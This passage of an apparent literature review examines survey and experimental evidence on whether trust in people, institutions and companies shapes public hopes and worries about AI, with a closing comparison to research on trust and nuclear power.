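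The result for generalized trust supports the carry-over view more than the targeted-distrust view. Schepman and Rodway expected trust in people to transfer to the people who design AI, and to some extent it seems to have done so, since respondents who thought badly of people in general were a little less hopeful. The study suggests that distrust of corporations had a real but modest effect on hopes. Neither kind of trust was the main influence on hopes. Age had a coefficient of −0.332 on the positive subscale, about twice the size of the coefficient for either kind of trust, and introverts were more favourable than extraverts on both subscales.

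### How far hopes and worries come apart

The two subscales correlate at 0.48, so people who see a lot of good in AI also tend to be less worried about it. A critic could object that both subscales may therefore measure a single attitude, running from liking AI to disliking it.

The separation is only partial. A correlation of 0.48 means that each subscale accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other. Correcting for measurement error, using the subscales' reliabilities (0.85 and 0.82), raises the correlation to about 0.57 and the shared variation to about a third, which still leaves most of the variation in each subscale unshared. Schepman and Rodway also compared a model with a single attitude to a model with two correlated attitudes, and the second fit the answers much better, both in this survey and in an earlier one with 304 other people.

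If hopes and worries follow a joint normal distribution and the two subscales correlate at 0.48, the formula from the previous section implies that about 34% of people who are more worried than the typical person are also more hopeful than the typical person. That share would be zero if hope and worry were a single attitude, and 50% if they were unrelated. Worried optimists are therefore less common than one might expect from two separate subscales, but still common.

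The correlation may also be high because both subscales mix expectations with feelings. "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" are almost opposites, while "Artificial Intelligence can provide new economic opportunities" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people" can both be true. Surveys that ask only about expected effects would probably find a weaker correlation between benefit and risk. In the Dalian meta-analysis, the average correlation between the two was −0.29, compared with −0.48 on this scale when higher scores on the negative statements mean more worry. The attitude-first view could explain the remaining correlation.

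### Supporting uses of AI that people do not trust

If people can believe in a technology's benefits despite distrust, they should sometimes support a use of it that they do not trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, looked for this in a survey of 1,008 American adults in October 2022. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of hypothetical cases to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

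Each case was a use of AI in one of five fields: cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation. The description also varied in how much control humans kept, how often the system was right (85%, 90% or 99% of the time) and who regulated it. Respondents then rated their support for the use and their trust in it on five-point scales.

Support was higher than trust in every field, and all of the gaps were statistically significant. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the gap was largest for police surveillance (0.059) and smallest for social media moderation (0.045). Kreps and colleagues call this a "trust paradox", a willingness to support or use technologies that one does not trust.

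The name makes the finding sound more dramatic than it is. A gap of 0.05 is a fifth of a step on the original five-point scale. It would arise if one in five answers was a step higher for support than for trust and the rest were the same. The regression results imply that average trust was about 3.3 out of 5 and average support about 3.5, both on the favourable side of the midpoint, so respondents did not distrust these uses on average. The gap may exist simply because "trust" is a more demanding word than "support". We also can't tell from the average gap how many people supported a use they actively distrusted, which is the number that matters here.

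Respondents rated their trust in the use of AI, but the experiment did not measure their trust in the companies or agencies behind it. Its closest test of the targeted-distrust view was to vary the regulator, which was a government agency, private industry or the users themselves. This made no significant difference to support or trust. The result counts slightly against the view, because people who distrust companies should be wary of AI when industry regulates itself. But the regulator was one of four features, and respondents may have paid more attention to accuracy. Raising accuracy from 85% to 99% raised both support and trust by nearly 0.4 of a step.

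Kreps and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why people might support technologies they don't trust. They proposed five reasons: fear of missing out, a belief that the benefits outweigh the risks, a belief that AI does a job more efficiently than humans, confidence that later versions will be safer, and transparency about how the technology works. Some respondents read about AI that either assisted or replaced human judgement in drones, driverless cars or social media moderation. A control group read only a sentence about AI in general. Compared with the control group, support and trust were lowest for moderation in which AI replaced people. The first four reasons helped to explain this drop, but transparency did not.

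These beliefs are plausible reasons for optimism, and three of them have little to do with the character of those in control. But they accounted for the falls in trust and support in almost the same way, and a belief that moves both by the same amount cannot explain why one is higher than the other. Kreps and colleagues say that the second experiment does not study the paradox directly.

### Vigilant trust in China

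A large Chinese survey provides better evidence that people can hold high hopes and strong worries together. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) used household interviews with 10,294 adults across 31 provinces, conducted from October 2024 to February 2025. Its questionnaire focused on the expected effects of AI, unlike the attitude scale in the British study. Six statements about benefits covered convenience, efficiency and cost, and eight about risks covered concerns such as lost jobs, privacy and bias. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents gave the benefits an average of 4.97 and the risks 4.50. The benefits and risks people expected were almost unrelated, with a correlation of only 0.065.

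Ding and colleagues propose the term "vigilant trust" for being open to a technology while still watching for what might go wrong. They point to two results. People with a more trusting stance (a general readiness to rely on automated systems) saw slightly more benefit and also slightly more risk. People who saw more risk were, if anything, a little more willing to accept AI (a correlation of 0.11).

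Both links are weak. Before any controls, trusting stance correlated at 0.306 with perceived benefit and at 0.038 with perceived risk. It seems safer to conclude that trusting people were as worried as everyone else than that trust made them more alert. The researchers inferred vigilant trust from this pattern of correlations and did not measure it. The pattern may also reflect knowledge, since people who knew more about AI saw more benefit and more risk. The researchers controlled for knowledge, but measured it with a short set of self-ratings. People who tend to agree with any statement would also appear both hopeful and worried. The main analysis left out the 36% of respondents who answered "do not know" to important questions, so it describes people who had opinions about AI.

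Ding and colleagues' more interesting result for the targeted-distrust view comes from asking separately whether automated systems are competent, whether they are benevolent (act in users' interests), and whether they have integrity (keep to accepted principles). People who rated competence one point higher saw 0.13 points more benefit and no significant difference in risk. People who rated benevolence one point higher saw 0.20 points less risk and only 0.03 points more benefit. Doubts about intentions therefore went mainly with fear of harm, and doubts about ability with expecting less benefit, as we would expect if people judge what a technology can do separately from what someone will do with it.

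Integrity fits this view less well. It is also a judgement of character, but it was associated with greater perceived benefit (0.16 points) and had no significant association with perceived risk. Each of the three judgements was measured with a single question about automated systems, not their owners. Respondents who doubted that such systems act in their interests may have been thinking of the companies that run them, but the survey doesn't show whether they were.

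### Trust in scientists and companies

Research on trust in the people behind AI gives less clear results. *In AI We Trust* (2025) reports a nationally representative American survey on whether people trust the main actors to manage AI responsibly. People who trusted them more also supported AI more, partly because they saw less risk and partly because they saw more benefit. Trust in those in control therefore seems to affect judgements of both risk and benefit, as on the carry-over view. The link between trust and support also differed between liberals and conservatives, so one account may not fit all Americans.

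*Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, which surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, is harder to interpret because its measure of "trust in science" is closer to optimism about science than to trust in scientists. It asked people whether science can overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. It is not surprising that people who chose the hopeful answer were also more hopeful about AI. On average, people who scored one point higher on the seven-point scale expected AI's effects to be 0.23 points more positive and were 0.17 points less concerned about eight possible outcomes, such as faked election videos or robots that care for the elderly.

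Another question in that survey comes closer to measuring trust in companies. Respondents rated how far they agreed that "the innovators of Silicon Valley" should have the freedom to innovate while planning for any side effects. Each additional point of agreement was associated with expectations that were 0.31 points more positive and concern that was 0.17 points lower. If distrust of companies mainly increased people's worries, we would expect agreement to have a stronger link with concern than with positive expectations.

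This is evidence against the targeted-distrust view, but it isn't strong. The question is partly about regulation, and people can want rules for companies they trust. More importantly, the scale for expected effects runs from negative to positive, so it doesn't distinguish added worries from reduced hopes. The researchers also controlled for several related opinions, including whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI. That opinion was associated with more concern (0.22 points), so controlling for it may have hidden some of the worry that comes with distrusting companies.

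Studies of people who use AI suggest that they distinguish the product from its owner. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, interviewed 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school. The interviewees' trust depended on whether the AI was accurate and whether they could check its answers. They mentioned privacy and the platforms' responsibilities as risks, or as conditions for trusting AI. The researchers then developed a ten-statement measure of trust, which did not cover these concerns, and tested it on 934 adults.

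The interviews are better evidence of the distinction than the measure is. The researchers' 14 candidate statements were all about the AI system itself, such as its abilities, honesty and explanations, so the statistical analysis could not show whether trust in the company is separate from trust in the system. To show that, a survey would have to ask the same people how good they think a particular AI product is, how much they trust its owner, and how much benefit and harm they expect from it.

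## The view that distrust of people makes machines more attractive

On the substitution view, people who distrust others find machines attractive because a machine can do a job that they don't trust a person to do honestly. For example, a driver who expects the police to demand bribes may be glad to see a speed camera, which will fine her if she speeds but will do the same to the mayor's son.

Unlike the carry-over and targeted-distrust views, this view predicts that distrustful people will be more optimistic than trusting people, at least about machines that replace humans.

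### Why a machine might seem the fairer judge

This view is most persuasive where one person has power over another and could abuse it. A housing clerk may move a cousin up the waiting list, and a judge may be biased against a defendant because of their accent. A computer program has no relatives to favor, and people may assume that it applies the same rule to everyone. Someone who thinks most clerks are crooked would therefore see more to gain from replacing them with a program than someone who thinks most are honest.

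In news, for example, *Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who doubt that journalists are independent of the government tend to like automated news selection as a replacement for editors. The paper suggests that these people may think AI is less biased than humans and harder to manipulate, and may also associate AI with American platforms, which they believe are beyond the reach of their own government's censors.

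Distrust of people can make someone prefer a machine without making her trust it more. Suppose Ana and Beth both rate a program that awards benefits 6 out of 10 for fairness, but Ana rates human officials 3 and Beth rates them 8. Ana would rather have the program decide, and Beth would rather have an official. If a survey asks how much they trust the program, both will answer 6. Distrust of people would go with greater trust in AI only if people judged machines partly by contrast with humans.

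The argument also applies only to some technologies. Corrupt officials make an automatic benefits system more appealing, but not a new battery or cancer drug. Even for benefits, a distrustful person has no reason to prefer the automatic system if she expects corrupt officials to buy a rigged one.

### Distrust and automated moderation

The most direct test comes from Molina and Sundar (2024), *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, who studied how harmful posts are identified on social media. They told 676 people in the United States that they were helping to test a moderation system still in development. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation, then saw one of four posts, which the system had either flagged or not. The researchers told some participants that an AI had made the decision, some that a human had, and some that the two had made it together.

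A companion paper by the same researchers, *When AI moderates online content*, describes a further variation in how open the system was with users. The most open version let them give feedback. Three sources, three levels of openness and two decisions made 18 combinations, with about 38 people in each.

Participants then answered questions about their distrust of others, their politics, their experience with technology and their trust in AI. Those who trusted other people less trusted the AI's decisions more. In Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, Sundar explains that these users seem to think of machines as "accurate, objective and free from ideological bias". Molina and Sundar call this mental shortcut the positive machine heuristic. People who apply the negative machine heuristic think machines can't make nuanced judgements.

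Experienced users of information technology showed the opposite tendency, trusting AI moderators less because they believed machines miss the nuances of human language. Substitution may therefore depend on an overly favorable view of machines, which people may lose as they see more of a machine's mistakes.

Conservatives were more likely than others to trust AI moderation. The researchers think this may stem from distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. But social media companies would run the AI moderators too. A conservative who suspects a company's human moderators of bias but trusts its AI must think the bias comes from the staff, not the company.

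The study is good evidence that distrust of people can go with trust in a machine, but it covers only moderation. That job suits the substitution view especially well, because people often complain that human moderators are biased. The study randomly assigned which participants heard that an AI had made the decision, but it could not do the same for distrust of other people, so some other difference between trusting and distrusting people could explain the link. Participants as a whole trusted AI moderators about as much as human ones.

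*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia. For each of 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. They mostly chose AI for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. Students who had reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose AI.

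The study's design makes this result hard to avoid. Each student had to pick one of five guides, so a student who ruled out priests and peers had only three options left, one of which was AI. Like Ana, such a student may prefer AI without trusting it much. The students' average trust rating was lower for AI (3.2) than for adults (3.7) or peers (3.6). With only 55 students, the study provides little evidence of how strong the pattern is.

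### Preferring an algorithm without distrusting people

Many people prefer a machine's advice whether or not they distrust humans. In Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), people making estimates and forecasts relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Researchers asked to predict the result expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience also relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

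Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, found the same preference in a card game. Their 171 volunteers had to guess whether a hidden card was higher or lower than the one before it. Some received suggestions they thought came from earlier players, and others received suggestions they thought came from an AI. All the suggestions were correct only by chance. People followed the ones they thought came from an AI more often and said they believed them more.

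These experiments show that people often think machines are competent. The substitution view also requires the preference for machines to be stronger among distrustful people. Participants had no reason to suspect an earlier player of dishonesty about a card, so they were probably drawn to the machine's accuracy rather than its honesty. Sharan and Romano found that people who felt in control of their own lives were less likely to follow suggestions from either a person or a machine. Some people seem readier than others to rely on any adviser, which is closer to the carry-over view.

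Research on fairness is more relevant. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, people tended to prefer that an algorithm rather than a human make a decision affecting them, but were happier with the decisions that humans made. People may therefore want a fair judge without being satisfied with the judge's rulings. Many studies also examine people's reluctance to use algorithms. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) note in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* that other researchers now dispute that this reluctance is the default. Schaap and colleagues' own account is that people weigh the better results a machine may offer against the loss of control over the decision.

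Schepman and Rodway found that introverts are more favourable to AI, which they think is "likely because of algorithm appreciation". This does not support the view that distrust makes machines more attractive, because introversion is not distrust and their analysis held generalized trust fixed. The introverts' preference is therefore additional to any effect of trust. An introvert may find a machine less tiring than a person. Scientific American suggests that generative AI can also help introverts put into words an idea that feels clear only in their own heads.

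### A negative correlation across 38 countries

The most general evidence for this view comes from comparing countries. *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (*Informatik-Spektrum*, 2026) compares national levels of trust in other people, from the World Values Survey, with trust in AI, from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Across 38 countries, those where fewer people trust others tend to trust AI more. The correlation is −0.346 (p = .033), or −0.406 (p = .011) when calculated from the countries' rankings, which reduces the effect of extreme values. The study interprets this as support for substitution, the idea that AI can compensate where people find each other untrustworthy.

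With a correlation of that size, interpersonal trust accounts for only about 12% of the variation between countries in trust in AI. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 38 countries. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60, a strong relation, to −0.03, almost none.

The outcome is trust in AI, not expected benefit. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025), which uses the same survey, describes its trust measure as seven questions about whether people are willing to rely on AI's output, share information with it and trust it. A woman who expects AI to find cures for several cancers may still refuse to tell a chatbot about her health. The correlation therefore can't show whether people in low-trust countries expect AI to do more good.

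Another part of the Melbourne survey comes closer to that question. According to Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 38% of people in advanced economies think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with half of people in emerging economies. The shares who trust AI are 39% and 57%. But the survey question puts benefits and risks on a single scale, so it can't measure expected benefit separately.

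### How countries and individuals can differ in opposite directions

According to the substitution view, an individual who distrusts other people will be drawn to machines. Inferring this claim about individuals from national averages would be an ecological fallacy, as invented figures for three countries with equal populations show.

| Country | People who trust others | Optimists among trusting people | Optimists among distrusting people | Optimists overall |
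|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 40% | 43% |
| C | 10% | 70% | 60% | 61% |

Within each country, trusting people are 10 percentage points more likely to be optimists, which fits the carry-over view. But less trusting countries have more optimists.

Putting everyone into one large survey without regard to country would not solve the problem. In the three countries together, 46% of trusting people and 47% of distrusting people are optimists, so trust would seem not to matter. Covariance, the quantity that a correlation rescales to run from −1 to 1, shows what has happened:

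covariance among all people = average covariance within countries + covariance between country averages

If each person scores 1 for trusting others and 0 for not, and likewise 1 or 0 for optimism, the equation becomes −0.002 = 0.018 − 0.020. The positive relation within countries and the negative one between them almost cancel out. Each can vary separately, so we cannot infer the sign of the relation within any country from the −0.346 across 38 countries.

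Country averages also don't show how much individuals differ. Suppose a tenth of the variation in people's trust in AI is between countries and the rest is between people in the same country. Then a factor that accounts for 12% of the variation between countries accounts for about 1% of the total variation.

### Income and democracy

Low-trust countries differ from high-trust ones in other ways, such as income, that may explain their greater trust in AI. The Economics Observatory has compared polling for Stanford's AI Index with national income. In every country with a GDP per person below $36,000, people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. People in rich countries such as the United States, Switzerland and Norway were the most cautious, although Singapore is both rich and optimistic.

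People in poorer countries may have good reasons, unrelated to distrust, to be hopeful about AI. The Observatory suggests that they may see AI as a way to modernise industry and make up for skill shortages, while people in richer countries worry about losing their jobs. Generative AI also automates service work, which is more common in rich countries. Gillespie and colleagues think that AI may offer greater relative benefits in emerging economies.

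Democracy is another rival explanation. Kiss and Rosa-García compared attitudes to AI in 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which runs from 0 to 10. With no other factors in the analysis, each additional point on the index was associated with 0.18 points less trust in AI on a seven-point scale. Democracy alone accounted for 47% of the variation in trust in AI between countries, about four times the share that interpersonal trust accounts for in the 38-country study.

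The link shrank as the researchers controlled for other national differences:

| Other factors held fixed | Change in trust in AI per point of democracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | 0.029 |
| Age, sex, education and GDP per person | −0.093 | 0.052 |
| Knowledge of AI, skill with it and training in it | −0.051 | 0.024 |
| All of these | −0.044 | 0.032 |

The link is no longer statistically significant once all the controls are included. Similar links between democracy and two other attitudes, acceptance of AI and the belief that it is trustworthy, remain significant. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that a regression on 47 countries can separate only a limited number of factors.

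The correlations in the 38-country study do not control for income or democracy. The 47% implies a correlation of about −0.69 between democracy and trust in AI. If democracy and interpersonal trust correlated at 0.5, an invented but plausible figure, democracy alone would produce a correlation of about −0.34 (−0.69 × 0.5) between interpersonal trust and trust in AI. That is almost exactly what the study found, so interpersonal trust would have no effect of its own. If democracy and interpersonal trust correlated at only 0.3, a standardized coefficient of about −0.15 would remain for interpersonal trust.

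A defender of the substitution view could reply that the role of democracy is consistent with it, because undemocratic governments may be more corrupt and their citizens may want machines for that reason. Kiss and Rosa-García instead link acceptance of AI to acceptance of authority. They suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions from above may mind less when a machine makes them, and that people tend to defend the institutions they live under.

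Gillespie and colleagues' findings favour the second explanation. People in emerging economies have more confidence that industry will develop and use AI in the public interest, and are more likely to think that AI's safeguards are adequate. The same is true of Romania compared with Denmark, where most people trust strangers. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reports from the Melbourne data that average trust in AI is 4.1 out of 7 in Romania and 3.8 in Denmark, and that Romanians also rate the safeguards more highly (4.2 against 3.7). Across all the countries, the strongest predictor of trust in AI was people's confidence in its regulation and in the organisations developing it. People who distrust strangers and officials but trust technology companies don't have the general distrust of humans that would make a machine attractive as an escape.

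### Who answers the surveys

The Melbourne survey used online panels. In rich countries, where almost everyone is online, panel members may resemble the rest of the population fairly well. In poorer countries they are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than average, and Gillespie and colleagues found that such people trust AI more. Online surveys could therefore make people in poorer countries look more trusting of AI than they are. Since poorer countries often have less interpersonal trust, this bias alone would push the correlation between interpersonal trust and trust in AI across countries in a negative direction.

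A broader survey had different results. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports on the Foundation's 2021 World Risk Poll, in which Gallup asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said mostly help and 28% mostly harm. The Foundation found the most distrust in low-income regions. In Tanzania 62% expected mostly harm, as did 57% in Kenya and Uganda, and at most 25% in each of these countries expected mostly help. In Eastern Asia 57% expected mostly help and 13% mostly harm.

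Internet access explains part of the difference between the surveys. In the World Risk Poll, 44% of people with access thought AI would mostly help, compared with 28% of those without. If those percentages held in a country where half the population is online, a survey that reached only internet users would find 44% with this view when the true figure was 36%. That 8-point error is less than half of the 18-point gap in trust that Gillespie and colleagues found between emerging and advanced economies.

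The results also differ for other reasons. The World Risk Poll took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the Melbourne survey two years after it. The poll's question is about the balance of help and harm, so what the Foundation calls "distrust" is an expectation about AI's effects. The poll also covered far more countries. Hope may be greatest in middle-income countries and lower in both the poorest, where many people have no access to the technology, and the richest, where many fear for their jobs. A sample of 38 countries with few very poor ones would then show only the decline in hope as countries get richer. If interpersonal trust is also low in the poorest countries, adding them would weaken the negative correlation.

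### Trusting an institution and wanting to replace it

Surveys of individuals avoid the problem of national averages, and most show that distrust of institutions goes with less enthusiasm for AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites a study in Taiwan in which people with little trust in government and business also had less trust in AI, and reports a similar pattern from cross-national research. In Britain, people with more generalized trust saw slightly more good in AI.

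Araujo and colleagues found evidence for both sides in a survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries in July 2019. People who trusted political institutions more were more positive about AI that recommends news or moderates social media. But people who trusted the media more were more negative about AI that writes or recommends news. A reader who thinks her newspaper's editors are biased may want a machine to do their job. Distrust seems to make AI more attractive when it would replace the distrusted people, and less attractive when they would be in charge of it.

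Araujo and colleagues also used the survey to test a prediction that follows from the substitution view. They expected people far from the political centre, who often feel that the mainstream media ignore them, to be more positive about AI in the media. These people were instead more negative about AI, both in the media and in society generally. People on the political right were more positive about AI in news, as the researchers had expected.

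### Whether AI is good or bad for humanity

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional data on 40,960 individuals from 24 country samples in the eighth round of the World Values Survey. Respondents judged whether AI is good or bad for humanity. This question is a closer measure of optimism than a question about trusting AI, although it too combines benefit and risk. Of the 33,803 people who chose one of the two answers, 57% said good, after weighting.

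Flanders and Nungsari trained a machine-learning model to predict each person's answer from 287 other pieces of information in the survey, then divided each prediction into contributions from the separate answers. A general belief that science and technology make the world better contributed by far the most, which fits the attitude-first view better than any view based on trust. Believing that other people are trustworthy was a secondary contributor, and it moved the prediction towards "good".

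People who distrust others were slightly less likely to think AI good for humanity. Of the findings, this one bears most directly on the substitution view, and it is evidence against it. But the evidence is thin, because Flanders and Nungsari give no separate figure for trust in people, so the size of the difference is unknown. They group 192 survey questions into 11 broader measures, including confidence in institutions and confidence in the media and experts, but none of these measures trust in most people. Trust in most people is also not among the predictors they name as recurring in several countries. Someone with access to the data could fill this gap by comparing trusting and distrusting people within each of the 24 samples.

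Flanders and Nungsari's measure of institutional legitimacy combines confidence that institutions are competent and honest with a belief that there is little corruption and that elections are fair. They divided the countries into three groups by their people's values, without using the answers about AI. One group of ten countries, including Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Peru, had the least confidence in its institutions and was also the least favourable to AI (57%, against 61% and 66% in the other groups). Within that group, people with more confidence in institutions were more likely to think AI good for humanity. If people wanted AI as a cure for corruption, we would expect the opposite.

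The researchers also sorted individuals into 11 types according to their values and social position. The type most favourable to AI, at 62%, consisted of secular people with liberal views on private life and rather little confidence in institutions or the media. Within that type, however, people with more confidence in institutions were more favourable to AI, which is the opposite of what substitution would predict. This is a real example of the pattern in the invented table. Differences between the types also account for only 0.7% of the variation in people's answers.

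Not all the results point the same way. Once the prediction model had taken a person's other answers into account, having more confidence in the government than their compatriots could push the prediction towards "bad". This fits the substitution view, but it may be weak evidence for it, because many of the survey's questions about confidence overlap, and a model can give one of them an odd sign when the others already account for what they share.

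Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways trust could affect opinions of AI. In the "stewardship" pathway, people think well of AI because they trust legitimate institutions to govern it responsibly. In the "substitution" pathway, they think well of it because they distrust the humans who now make the decisions. They say their data can't identify either pathway, because the survey doesn't ask whether people want AI to replace a particular institution. Someone who says AI is good for humanity may be imagining a tool used by a competent health service, or a replacement for a corrupt tax office.

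The two pathways could also operate at once and offset each other. Suppose that 60% of people think of AI as a tool of existing institutions, and that among them a given increase in confidence in institutions raises the chance of a favourable answer by 4 percentage points. The other 40% think of AI as a replacement, and among them the same increase lowers the chance by 6 points. The average effect is then 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0, so a survey would show no effect of confidence in institutions. A small positive average effect is likewise compatible with a fair amount of substitution.

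Flanders and Nungsari propose separating the pathways with an experiment that describes the same AI system to everyone but varies which institution uses it, who owns it, who benefits and how closely humans oversee it. For example, a tax office might use the system to help its inspectors in one description and to replace them in another. If both pathways are real, people who distrust the tax office should prefer replacing the inspectors, and people who trust it should prefer keeping them.

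## Nuclear power and the kind of trust that matters

People's trust in strangers may differ from their trust in those who run and regulate nuclear power stations. Someone who trusts most strangers, for example, may still suspect a station's operator of hiding leaks. If researchers already know how far a person trusts the operators and regulators, they may learn little more about her views on nuclear power by asking whether she trusts people in general. Nuclear power is a good subject for testing this because researchers have asked the public about its risks for decades, and the 2011 Fukushima accident let them study how people's views respond when those in charge fail badly.

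### Two kinds of trust in four countries

Viklund (2003), in *Risk Policy*, analysed questionnaires from 1996, when the media were marking ten years since the Chernobyl accident. About 2,050 Swedes, 1,350 French people, 1,000 Spaniards and 1,000 Britons took part, in three waves. They rated the size of many risks from 0 to 7, and how much they trusted their country's authorities to protect people against 19 of them. Viklund calls this second rating specific trust, which is a form of institutional trust.

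The third wave also included a 42-statement scale of what Viklund calls general trust. It covers belief in people's honesty, belief in social harmony, trust in politicians and trust in corporations. Only the first two resemble generalized trust. The scale was not in the French questionnaire, so its results come from about 750 Swedes, 500 Spaniards and 250 Britons.

| Country | Correlation of general trust with perceived risk | Correlation of specific trust with perceived risk |
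|---|---|---|
| UK | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| Sweden | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Spain | −0.23 | about 0 |
| France | not asked | −0.17 |

General trust accounted for about 20% of the variation in perceived risk in the UK, 11% in Sweden and 5% in Spain. Specific trust accounted for less in every country where Viklund could compare the two. This was surprising because Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth had argued that trust looks unimportant only when researchers ask about it too generally, and Viklund's supervisor, Lennart Sjöberg, had found in earlier data that specific trust was the better predictor.

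Specific trust also added almost nothing to general trust as a predictor of perceived risk. With the countries combined, perceived risk correlated at −0.37 with general trust and −0.18 with specific trust, and the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.41. These correlations imply standardized regression coefficients of about −0.36 for general trust and −0.03 for specific trust when both are included. Specific trust was also not a significant predictor in Viklund's own regression, which allowed for differences between countries.

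Viklund suspects that the general scale did better because it includes trust in politicians and companies, so the result may not mean that trust in strangers matters more than trust in regulators. The question about specific trust asked only about the authorities' ability to protect people. A Swede who thought the nuclear inspectorate competent but the power companies dishonest could express only the first opinion in answering it.

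Viklund's Swedish figures allow a rough separation of the two. Trust in corporations mostly correlated with perceived risk at −0.30 or more strongly, and the other three parts of the scale, including belief in people's honesty, at about −0.20. The four parts correlated with one another at between 0.50 and 0.70. The same formula gives a coefficient between about −0.07 and 0.02 for belief in people's honesty when trust in corporations is held fixed, and about −0.3 for trust in corporations when belief in honesty is held fixed.

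So Swedes who trusted companies equally seem to have perceived about the same risk, however honest they thought other people were. Trust in people goes with lower perceived risk, as it did in Switzerland, but in Sweden trust in institutions could explain most of that link. The calculation uses rounded correlations, and it can't be repeated for the UK or Spain, where no part of the scale stood out.

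### Whether nuclear power is special

In Sweden and France, trust mattered more for the perceived risk of nuclear power than for that of other hazards. Specific trust accounted for 12% of the variation in the nuclear risk Swedes perceived to themselves, compared with 3% for other kinds of radiation and 2% for hazards unrelated to radiation. The French figures were 9%, 2% and 0%. In the UK, however, specific trust accounted for 8% of the variation in perceived nuclear risk and 12% for hazards unrelated to radiation. Viklund's general conclusion that nuclear risks depend more on trust therefore does not hold there on this measure.

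Viklund thinks trust may matter more for nuclear power partly because most people know little about it. The data gave this idea some support, but Pauer and colleagues found none in their later study.

The size of the link also depends on how researchers word the outcome. In the UK, people's expectations of how competent various authorities would be in a nuclear accident accounted for 41% of the variation in how secure they thought their country's nuclear power was. The share was 28% in Sweden and 14% in Spain. When Viklund used the perceived risks of nuclear power as the outcome instead, the share fell to 11% among the same Britons, 11% in Sweden, and very little in Spain and France. The larger figures partly reflect overlap between the questions, because believing that the authorities would handle an accident well is already close to believing that the plants are secure.

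People's views of nuclear power also seem to be related to their trust in particular institutions. The best predictor of perceived security was trust in the nuclear regulator in Sweden and trust in the national government in the UK. In the United States, *Future of Nuclear Power*, which analyses a national survey, found that people with more trust in the institutions that govern nuclear power saw less risk in it and viewed it more favourably. Trust in environmental institutions did not predict attitudes to nuclear power. If a general readiness to trust explained support, we would expect trust in both sets of institutions to predict it.

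Trust explains even less of the difference in fear between countries. Swedes gave risks an average of 3.0 and Britons 3.2, against 4.1 in Spain and 4.5 in France. Sweden also had the most trust, but the French and Spanish respondents who trusted their authorities most, with the maximum score of 7, saw larger risks than the Swedes who trusted theirs least. UPF, a university in Barcelona, reports that Spain and France rank low on trust in both people and institutions, that Finland ranks high, and that surveys about the nuclear sector show a similar pattern. More trusting countries can therefore be less fearful mainly for reasons other than trust.

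All of this concerns perceived risk. Viklund's comparison of trust and risk says nothing about whether distrustful people expected less good from nuclear power.

### The same people before and after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to a severe accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi power plant in Japan. For *Acceptance of nuclear power*, Siegrist and Visschers (2013) had surveyed people in German-speaking Switzerland by post the previous autumn. They surveyed them again immediately after the accident and in October 2011, and 463 people answered all three times.

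Acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately on average, but each person's answers at different times correlated highly. These findings are compatible. If everyone's score had dropped by half a point, the average would have fallen but the correlation would have been perfect, because the people who were keenest before would still have been keenest afterwards. People's views before the accident also strongly influenced how they rated scenarios with different shares of nuclear power. Many seem to have interpreted the accident through opinions they already held.

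In another 2013 analysis, Visschers and Siegrist examined what influenced acceptance of nuclear power. According to *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, which summarises their results, trust greatly affected both perceived risk and perceived benefit just before and just after the accident, and influenced acceptance through them. Trust therefore seems to have affected acceptance in the same way as in Koralesky and colleagues' surveys on genetic engineering in farming. The effect on perceived benefit does not fit easily with the targeted-distrust view.

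That result depends on a model in which trust comes first. *Understanding public trust in information about interim nuclear waste storage*, a survey about an interim store for nuclear waste, instead used people's worries to predict their trust. People who were concerned about genetic harm from radiation had about a fifth of the odds of trusting the authorities' information that unconcerned people had (an odds ratio of 0.19). If half of the unconcerned people trusted it, for example, only about 16% of the concerned people would. But the same association could just as well mean that distrust makes people worry. Following people over time helps show which comes first only if researchers check both whether earlier trust predicts later changes in perceived benefit and risk, and whether earlier liking predicts later changes in trust.

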